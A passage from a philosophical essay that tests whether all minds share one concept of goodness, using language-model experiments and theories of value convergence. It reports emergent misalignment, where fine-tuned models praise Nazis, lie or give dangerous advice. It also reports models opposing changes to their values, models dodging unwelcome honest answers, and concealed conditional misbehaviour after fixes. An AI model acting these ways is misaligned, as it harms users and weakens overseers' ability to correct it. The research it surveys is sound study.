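How much a believer should lower his confidence therefore depends on why he believes that everyone is good deep down. If it just seemed obvious to him, he should lower it a good deal. If he believes it because, like Wang Yangming, he thinks a single principle runs through all things, these experiments barely weaken his argument, though he still has to defend the principle.

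## What do artificial minds show?

Geddes made his claim in order to predict how a machine far more intelligent than people would behave. If more intelligence only helps a mind see one shared goodness more clearly, artificial minds should increasingly agree about good and evil as they become more capable. If goals are all that hides this goodness, a machine that acquires bad goals should still have the concept of goodness behind them.

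Experiments on today's language models can test only part of this. The models learn by predicting the next word in text, nearly all of which people wrote. A model that can tell right from wrong may therefore have learned the difference from us, as a student can learn Roman law without having any of it in mind beforehand. Nobody knows whether the models have experiences, and if they don't, the presence claim doesn't cover them. Experiments can still show whether more capable models have a more unified view of what is good, and how training a model to do harm affects that view.

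### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So it seems to have mattered that the model was giving people bad code without a good reason.

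A follower of Geddes could take this result as support. If a model's conduct in programming, medicine and politics gets worse all at once, perhaps a single concept of goodness guides it in all three.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what had changed inside the model. They first showed that training on wrong advice can corrupt a model as well as training on bad code can. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, health and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The same training also corrupted a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

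They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the corrupted copies behave better. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, such as deliberately bad advice given as a joke.

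Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its reading, including villains. Training on bad answers strengthens its imitation of villains, because they are the characters likely to give such answers, and the model then takes on the rest of their behaviour. Similarly, an actor playing a man who sells faulty brakes will probably play him as a liar in other matters, because films portray such men that way. This explains why one kind of badness brings others with it, using only what the model has learned about characters from its reading.

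### Does bad training destroy the concept of goodness?

The evidence most favourable to Geddes comes from an experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 41 per cent, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56 to 46 per cent. Before this training, they had recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with honesty. When they added that pattern to the corrupted model, its honesty score rose to 75 or 79 per cent, depending on the method, which was above its original level. In Leibniz's terms, the bad training had obscured the model's honesty without blotting it out. However, the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 21 or 24 per cent.

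But the researchers had to push the model towards honesty rather than just remove something that was suppressing it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to removing a filter in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, that helped it to answer harmful requests but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Setting between five and ten weights in every million to zero made models much less able to give harmful answers, even when the researchers used tricks that normally get round a model's refusals. Weights they found using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and for instructions on hurting people. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers.

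The harmful weights were easy to separate mainly in models whose makers had already trained them to behave well. In one family of models, Orgad and colleagues saw the separation develop gradually during that training. When they disabled a model's ability to refuse as well as its harmful weights, it often answered harmful requests with gibberish, and no kinder behavior emerged. These findings weaken an interpretation Geddes could offer, that the researchers had cut away the bad part and left the good part working.

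Researchers also disagree about how unified badness is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared 822 prompts with the material used for the bad training. Prompts that were more similar to that material, as measured inside the model before the training, tended to get more evil answers afterwards (the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73). Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the misbehaviour by about half, although the content was the same.

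They also compared the internal patterns associated with misbehaviour. In one model, the patterns from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means the same direction). The patterns from bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code pattern from a model corrupted by medical advice made it worse. These results are hard to reconcile with a single switch between good and evil, although Wang and colleagues found their toxic persona active in every corrupted copy of GPT-4o, including those trained on code. The two teams studied different models with different tools, which may explain some of the conflict.

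Geddes's view allows for many kinds of badness, because he thinks personal goals can obscure goodness in many ways, but it requires the goodness behind those goals to be the same. The surviving honesty pattern is consistent with this, but it is evidence about only one virtue in one model, and that model had already learned honesty.

### Do more capable models agree about what is good?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 23 language models, at first seems to support the prediction about intelligence. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders to account for any tendency to pick the first.

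Weaker models often preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, preferences were circular in this way for fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. The better two models did on a test of general knowledge, the more closely their rankings of the outcomes tended to match.

The values they came to share are less encouraging. Most of the models had similar views on American politics, and more capable ones were more opposed to having their values changed later. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own well-being more than a middle-class American's. However, more capable models usually cared less for power that depends on physical force. Geddes could attribute the ugly preferences to Personal Morality. But he says that Personal Morality makes minds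 differ, and the models' opposition to having their values changed grew along with their agreement. If what capable models share is Universal Morality, then that opposition is part of it.

Later work questions whether the models' values are so orderly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements, most of them adapted from the same list, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A set might run, for instance, from a charity that gives ten villages clean water to one that gives it to a million. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed:

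| Model | Answering at once | With time to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models did better with reasoning, but the largest did worse than the middle one with or without it. The right-hand column may give Geddes some support, since a mind that thinks before answering is using more of its intelligence. But a model, like the coherent Caligula, can rank outcomes consistently and still rank them badly.

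In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, which makes their choices stronger evidence of their preferences than statements alone. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, but many of these had nothing to do with morality. Models avoided tedious work, took opportunities for something like leisure, and preferred technical jobs to selling property. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even when those answers would have helped, which most people would call a small vice.

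A more direct test of Geddes's prediction is whether bigger models take better moral positions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared models of different sizes within three families, ranging overall from 4 billion to 235 billion weights. It found no systematic link between a model's size and how readily it accepted limits on human rights. Some limits are reasonable, so accepting them isn't a simple measure of goodness, but if bigger models had a clearer view of one morality, their answers should have shifted in some direction.

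### A universal trace or a digest of human writing?

Language models have something like a general distinction between good and bad. This could be a trace of a morality that every mind contains or a compressed version of what people have written. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models become alike because their makers train them on much the same text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, and that training on mostly English text biases them towards Western values. Larger models could therefore agree more because they learn the same text better, even if there is no morality common to every mind.

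One way to decide between the explanations is to change the text a model learns from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch on almost the same text, changing only what it said about AI. They then asked each model what an AI should do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one dangerous option. The model trained on the unaltered text chose the dangerous option 45 per cent of the time. Removing most of the text about AI lowered this to 31 per cent. When stories and articles about badly behaved AIs were added, making up about 1 per cent of the text, the figure rose to 51 per cent, while the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 per cent. On questions from sources that the added text didn't draw on, the text about well-behaved AIs still cut the figure from 40 to 6 per cent, but the text about badly behaved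 AIs made no difference.

Talkie is a language model trained only on English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences on twelve moral topics, and the two models took opposite sides on ten. Talkie's answers included that hitting a misbehaving child is "justifiable" and that interracial marriages fail because racial differences are hostile to harmony. The researchers picked topics on which people disagree, so the result exaggerates the overall gap between the models. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take sides, because it had avoided doing so in 94 of 300 earlier attempts.

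Geddes could answer that Talkie is a much weaker model and sees goodness less clearly. But Talkie gives definite opinions that many people held before 1930, whereas a blurred view might be expected to produce vague answers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller one produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one, about three times the size, produced something that reads like a population study, with invented and contradictory figures about foreign Jews. One sample from each model proves little, but the extra size seems to have improved the imitation of scholarship more than the morals.

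The distinction inside the models also mixes moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, which a concept of moral goodness should not do. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds. On a scale from −10 to 10, one model rated a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 and one about paying for clean water 9.29. Human raters kept grammar and morality apart. Many models also rated an object as cheaper if it appeared in a description of a crime. The models had learned our moral judgments well, though. Their moral ratings were much better, and in one case almost perfectly matched people's (a correlation of 0.98).

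Learning from human writing would explain the general distinction, the leaks and the old prejudices in models, while a universal trace would explain only the distinction. But models could still have picked up the trace indirectly, because if people do have a complete morality in them, some of it has presumably got into their books. Experiments on models that learned from those books can't show where the writers got their morality.

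### A distinction that works in both directions

A mind needs to know good from bad to be reliably bad. A novelist with no idea of kindness couldn't write a convincing torturer, because he wouldn't know what to leave out. The same knowledge can serve good or bad goals, so it isn't surprising that a corrupted model keeps its honesty pattern, or that researchers can use one feature to make a model either better or worse.

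*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls emergent misalignment a mildly hopeful sign, because training a model to behave well in one respect may improve it in others. But it argues that a model can have a concept of goodness without being moved by it, and that a little training can make today's models profess either virtue or vice. It also gives a reason to doubt that the concept is accurate, which is that Llama 2, an older model, refused to explain how to gut a fish, saying this wasn't ethical.

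If Geddes is right that goodness is already present and only obscured by goals, a model should slide back towards goodness when the pressure to be bad stops, but it shouldn't slide towards badness when the pressure to be good stops. One result seems to fit this prediction. Betley's team used 6,000 examples to corrupt GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues undid nearly all of the damage with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well.

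The comparison isn't fair, though. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o extensively to behave well before anyone corrupted it, so the 120 examples may only have returned it to old habits. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training, and found that the quick recovery largely disappeared once they allowed for differences in answer length. *Conditional misalignment* adds that after some apparent cures, models pass the usual tests but misbehave when something in the conversation resembles the bad training. A fairer experiment would start with a model trained from the beginning to be cruel, and test whether it became kind as easily as GPT-4o became cruel.

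### A mind that never read our books

Even that model would have learned from human writing. To test the presence claim properly, researchers would need a capable mind formed without any human moral data. None of these experiments had one, and Talkie also learned from people, though different ones.

Filtering praise and blame out of the training text would be very hard, because they run through novels, court reports, restaurant reviews and arguments about football. Tice and colleagues could find discussion of AI by searching for telltale words, and they still had to replace about 9 per cent of their main training text to remove most of it. A mind that grew up in a simulated world with no human language would be a cleaner case. Its makers would still have to give it a goal, so they should make many such minds with different goals, some of which reward sharing and some theft.

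If these minds depended on each other, they might learn to keep promises only because it benefited them. A more revealing test would be a mind that needed nobody and met a weak creature that could do nothing for it. If minds like that regularly came to treat the creature's pain as a reason to help, whatever goals they had started with, Geddes would have a kind of evidence that no language model can provide.

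## How does the claim differ from the view that human values would converge?

The view that human values would converge holds that people would agree about right and wrong if they knew more and reflected well. It resembles the claim that every mind contains a complete concept of goodness, because both treat today's moral disagreements as shallow. But people could come to agree without having had that concept from the start, so someone can accept convergence and still doubt that mice and machines contain a complete morality.

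Either view could be true without the other. Astronomers in rival countries agree about the distance to the Moon because they have measured it, not because they were born knowing it. People might likewise come to agree about morality by learning the same things from experience and from each other. Everyone might also have a complete concept of goodness and still never agree, if their goals hid it too well for reflection to uncover.

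### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with disapproval. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone goes through, has no personal stake or passions in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because requiring the observer to know already what was wrong would make the definition circular. An encyclopedia entry, *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, reports the objection that the definition is circular anyway because impartiality is a moral ideal. The entry also suggests the reply that impartiality isn't obviously a moral ideal, since philosophers disagree about whether it is morally desirable.

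Firth wrote that any plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that it is unclear how people could know what such a being would think, or why they should care. Ben-Moshe prefers an older idea from Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to see themselves through the eyes of those who judge them. They then notice that real onlookers are often biased or ill-informed, and imagine one who is neither.

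This imagined spectator can still share the prejudices of its society. A slaveholder might be scrupulously fair to other slaveholders and never consider the slaves. Ben-Moshe thinks the slaveholder reaches a universal standpoint only when he stops restricting whose point of view counts. People build this kind of conscience by living together, so someone who grew up alone presumably wouldn't have it, even in a hidden form.

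Firth's definition refers to "any" ideal observer, so it matters whether all ideal observers would react alike. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, says they might agree on some moral issues but not others. Only the issues they agree on would then have objective answers.

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, used an idealised adviser to explain what is good for one person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If Lonnie had full information and reasoned without mistakes, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids, so that is what is good for him. This conclusion follows from his desire to feel better and from facts about his body that he doesn't know, so he needn't have a hidden desire for clear liquids.

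Each person has a separate adviser, and Railton doesn't need the advisers to agree. If two castaways have one bottle of water, each adviser may want his own castaway to get it. To explain what is morally right, Railton considered what it would be rational to approve of if everyone's interests counted equally.

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith's theory did require agreement. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. The ideal self has to give advice, not just set an example. For instance, a squash player might feel like hitting his opponent. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake hands, but if the real man went that close, he might swing his racket. The calm version would therefore want him to leave the court.

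Michael Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever they had wanted to begin with. Such agents have no relevant false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, and have worked their desires into a coherent set. He admitted that if they wouldn't agree, there are no reasons of the kind that morality needs, and error theorists such as Mackie are right. As evidence that they would, he pointed out that moral argument had helped to end deep disagreements over slavery and women's rights. This gives his claim some support, but Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants to maximise suffering, is a difficult case, because Smith has to say that Caligula is making some mistake in his reasoning, even if nobody can find it.

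### What would humankind want?

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a plan for a machine rather than a theory of what "wrong" means. It starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

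To find out what humankind wants in this sense, the machine would do roughly the following:

1. Model the people now alive, in as much detail as it needs.
2. Predict what they would want if they knew more and could think faster and better.
3. Allow for the ways in which they wish they were different, such as having less hatred.
4. Predict how they would influence each other if they went on growing up together.
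5. Find the wishes that many of them would then share.
6. Act on those wishes, and leave other choices open.

Yudkowsky names three things that should make the machine more cautious. "Spread" is uncertainty about what someone would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is today.

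The result isn't a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The machine shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. (Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky began to doubt that they belonged in the machine's starting instructions, and he left both the rules and the doubt in the paper.)

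He expected knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, while goodwill adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. However, hatreds cancel out only if they are about equally strong. If nearly everyone despised one small minority, that hatred would add up too.

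Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility that the machine might find nothing humankind can be said to want. In that case, it must not force an answer. The designers could let it look further ahead or take the steps in a different order, but only a few times, because someone who tries enough versions will eventually get the result he hoped for. If those attempts also fail, the machine should shut down safely.

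People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20 per cent of people turn out to care about being nice, and the other 80 per cent vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance, because doing so would impose the programmers' morality on everyone else. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off but could not change anything.

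Geddes's machine would have its own complete concept of goodness, so human disagreement needn't stop it, whereas Yudkowsky's would have to get its values from people. Yudkowsky sounded a little like Geddes when he wrote that he might have some light in him that he hadn't noticed but would recognise if someone pointed it out, and when he asked critics who think people are rotten where their idea of something better comes from, if not from a human mind. But he didn't think the light was in every mind, or even in every human one. He wrote that a six-month-old baby has nothing in its mind to indicate that it should become an adult, and that a machine extrapolating the baby's wishes alone might produce a super-intelligent infant.

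A person's extrapolated wishes depend partly on things outside their mind, so they are not already settled there in the way that the answer to a sum is settled before anyone works it out. Nothing in Fred's mind determines which box holds the diamond, so the machine has to supply that fact. What he would want after fifty more years also depends on whom he meets and on luck. Where there is a lot of spread in what he might come to want, he does not yet have a single set of extrapolated wishes.

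The main differences between these views are as follows:

| | Whose minds it covers | When the content exists | What should produce agreement | What follows if people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geddes | All sentient minds | Now | The same goodness in every mind | Personal goals are hiding it |
| Firth | Imaginary ideal observers | Real people needn't have it | Full knowledge and impartiality | If ideal observers split, the question has no objective answer |
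| Railton, on a person's good | Each person separately | The facts hold now, but the person may not know them | Nothing | Different things are good for different people |
| Michael Smith | All fully rational agents | After ideal reasoning | Rationality | If ideal reasoning doesn't remove the disagreement, moral judgments are false |
| Yudkowsky | People now alive | After extrapolation | Knowledge, reflection and growing up together | The machine leaves the matter open or shuts down |

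Convergence is the riskier claim, as the last column shows, because Michael Smith and Yudkowsky both describe a result that would count as failure. Geddes can attribute any disagreement to personal goals, which protects his claim but makes it harder to test.

### The same machinery in every human being

Yudkowsky argued on biological grounds in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that all human beings have the same complex mental machinery. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and one person in ten has each of them, independently of the others. Only one person in a million would have all six. The adaptation would help almost no one, so natural selection couldn't make the genes more common. Instead, evolution builds such machinery one gene at a time, and each gene has to become nearly universal before another that depends on it gains much of an advantage.

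The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides had already worked out this reasoning in detail in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They compare a complex adaptation to a car engine, which stops if someone replaces one part with one from a very different engine. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every generation, so if people had different engines, their children would get a useless mixture of parts. Even the differences between men and women mostly come from genes that both sexes carry, and a genetic switch determines which ones become active.

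This is a good reason to expect more agreement among people than between people and machines. But a shared mechanism need not be a good one. Tooby and Cosmides think people also share mechanisms for aggression and sexual jealousy. They add that the same mechanism can respond differently to different surroundings. In their example, it might make people aggressive where others victimise the peaceful, and peaceful where others punish aggression. Two people with the same mechanisms could therefore grow up with quite different values.

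People's mental machinery isn't quite identical, either. Tooby and Cosmides accept that single genes can vary, and that people may inherit different thresholds for anger, so that some have a "shorter fuse". In his 2010 essay *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, Kaj Sotala stresses that such minor adaptations can spread quickly and have large effects. The essay summarises a contested book on recent human evolution, but one of its examples is a Russian experiment that bred friendly foxes from wild ones in only forty years. That was too little time for a new kind of brain to evolve, yet the foxes came to enjoy human company.

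Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also pointed out that a trait can do well because it is rare, in which case selection keeps several versions of it. A few cheats may prosper among honest people, for instance, but do badly once everyone cheats. These objections don't refute most of the argument about complex machinery, but they do mean that people may begin reflecting with somewhat different feelings about the same things.

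### Same rules, different endings

Small differences at the start can become large ones after reflection. Suppose that Clara and Omar share three beliefs, and rate how sure they are of each on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Belief | Clara | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Only the results of an act make it right or wrong | 7 | 6 |
| It is wrong to push a man off a bridge, even to save five people | 6 | 7 |
| It is wrong to break a promise to a dying man, even if that would do slightly more good | 5 | 5 |

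The belief that only results matter conflicts with each of the others. Clara and Omar both take the conflicts one at a time and give up whichever belief they are less sure of. They start with the bridge, where Clara stops thinking that it is wrong to push the man and Omar stops thinking that only results matter. Clara then gives up her belief about the promise too, because she is less sure of it than of the belief about results (5 against 7). Omar keeps his belief about the promise, because nothing he still believes conflicts with it.

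They began with the same three beliefs and now share none. Both are consistent, and neither has made a factual mistake or broken the rule. They even disagree about the promise, which they were equally sure of at the start. The result also depends on the order. If they had started with the promise, Omar would have given it up by 6 to 5 and ended with only his belief about the bridge.

A better rule might lead them to agree. If they both had to choose the simplest theory, Omar might adopt Clara's view. But he would have to accept that simplicity matters more than the man on the bridge, and he may not. Michael Smith could reply that fully rational people would have more to reason from than their initial confidence, and would find a reason that settled the matter. Geddes could say that personal goals had distorted the scores, but he would need to know what goodness contains to tell whose scores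 were more distorted.

### Will people converge on the good?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, uses the example of two people who walk away from the same spot. After 10 metres they must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may not be. If their directions differ by five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres and nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people have so far done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement is weak evidence of where more reflection would take them.

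The essay is part of a series on how good the future could be if humanity survives. Its question is whether most people with power would come to the correct view of what makes the future good and then act on it. In the introduction to the series, *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) explains that this doesn't assume moral realism, because anti-realists can read "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

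People today widely agree that health and wealth are good, but Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a life of uninterrupted bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might find that life nearly worthless. Even two people who came to think that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

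Moral progress is also weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, because we judge past values by our own, and by that standard history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Some of the agreement came from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the American government pushed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Slaves, workers and women could also demand better treatment, which chickens in factory farms can't do.

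Forethought doubts that people would converge whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view may well strike most people as strange, and they may not want to act on it. Those who suspect that learning the truth would change their motives may prefer not to learn it. If realism is false, people would converge only if they settled many open questions in exactly the same way, including how to reflect, and nothing makes that likely. By contrast, if Geddes is right that a complete concept of goodness is present in every mind, people who set aside their own goals should find the correct view familiar, because they had it in them all along.

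People who disagree may still be able to trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, and a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority all the others within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought thinks a very good future is most likely to come about through compromises like this. But trade also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extort concessions from someone who does. A compromise also needs at least some people to have reached the right view, though nowhere near everyone.

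### Compassion as a law of nature

Other writers have tried to derive a universal ethic from the way the world works rather than from what people would value after reflection. In *Universal Ethics*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2004) starts from the idea that patterns tend to continue, and that those that spread in the short term usually last in the long term. Natural selection is an example, since genes that produce many offspring now will probably be common later. Goertzel treats a mind as a collection of patterns. If each pattern tends to preserve itself, he argues, a mind will want other minds that share its patterns to flourish, and this is compassion. His account would explain why people care most about those who resemble them.

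Goertzel's ethic covers as many minds as Geddes's and is likewise already at work in them. But a pattern can spread without wanting anything, as a growing crystal does, and Goertzel puts "wants" in quotation marks when he writes that a pattern "wants" to perpetuate itself. A mind made of such patterns needn't care about similar minds. Cruelty is also a pattern, and by Goertzel's own reasoning, nastiness can sustain itself just as compassion can. He says that compassion spreads among compassionate creatures because they reward it, but that a compassionate creature among nasty ones will fare badly.

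Goertzel claims much less for his ethic than Geddes does. He calls it descriptive and thinks one needs further values to decide how much compassion is best. His own are freedom, growth and joy. He thinks complete compassion would preserve every existing pattern and leave no room in a finite universe for new ones. He also sees little hope that an immensely powerful machine would care much about humans in particular, and suggests giving it a universe so large that caring a little would be enough.

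### Goodness as other people's messages

John Wentworth reverses Geddes's picture in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). He thinks people find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which ones feel "yummy" or fill them with longing. His own list includes a night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. He learned about goodness, by contrast, through instructions from parents, teachers and books to share his toys, obey the rules and not pick his nose. In his view, what people call goodness consists of the messages they spread about what others should value.

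Geddes thinks goodness is inside a person and the person's goals hide it, whereas Wentworth thinks goodness mostly comes from outside and can hide what a person really values. For example, a gay man who grows up hearing that his desires are wrong may still have them but feel ashamed. Wentworth allows that values and goodness overlap, especially in love for other people. He also warns against carelessly rejecting goodness, because someone who ignores it may lose his friends or go to prison.

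One reader objected that people adopt some of these messages as their own values. A twelve-year-old girl may sincerely love a style of clothes because older girls wear it. Wentworth agreed that once the clothes themselves excite her, they are part of her values, wherever she got the idea. But then a person can also learn kindness from other people and truly value it, so the distinction between values and goodness doesn't depend on where they came from.

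Another reader values helping sick friends but finds buying their groceries merely annoying. If only yummy things count as values, helping these friends isn't one, which suggests that Wentworth is describing desires rather than values. Ruth might find saving money on heating very satisfying and feel nothing about her tenants' comfort, but still decide, after thinking it over, that their comfort matters more.

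A third reader asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and knows that everyone else thinks it wrong. Wentworth answered that the sadist would have practical reasons to stop, such as wanting to keep his friends. He added that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it. In that world, people's values might converge completely after careful reflection without making the animals any better off.
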